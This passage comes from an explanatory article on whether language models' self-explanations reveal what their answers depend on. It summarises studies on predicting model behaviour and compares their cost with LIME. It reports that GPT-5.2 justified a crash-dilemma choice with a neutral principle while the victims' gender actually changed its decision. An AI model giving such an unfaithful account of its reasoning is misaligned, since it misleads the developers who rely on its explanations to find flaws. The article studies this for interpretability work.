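Even a high success rate is weak evidence that a model can identify what its answers depend on, because changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse the answer of almost any competent sentiment classifier. An edit reveals a shortcut only if it changes the model's answer but not the correct label, and the experiment didn't require such edits.

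Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a self-explanation helps someone else predict the model's behaviour. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most were short descriptions of people, such as heart patients, that differed in at most two characteristics. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

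(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. But the score was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower when the explanation came from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the task, which another strong model can also write, and not from information that only the original model has about its decision.

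Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A developer who trusted the explanation would have missed that the victims' gender changed the decision.

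The benefit also depends on who reads the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested older models on yes/no questions and found that explanations helped both people and language models predict the answers to edited questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model but only 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without them. The gains also varied with the type of edit.

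None of these experiments planted a shortcut and checked whether the model's self-explanation included it, so they don't show whether self-explanations can replace LIME for debugging. They do support using self-explanations as a cheap way to find suspected shortcuts, which are also cheap to test. The earlier "tablet" test needs about 600 queries, 200 for the original reviews and 400 for the two altered versions of each. At 300 tokens per query and the GPT-4o price, the test costs about $0.45, roughly an eighth of the cost of one default LIME explanation, and it needs only labels.
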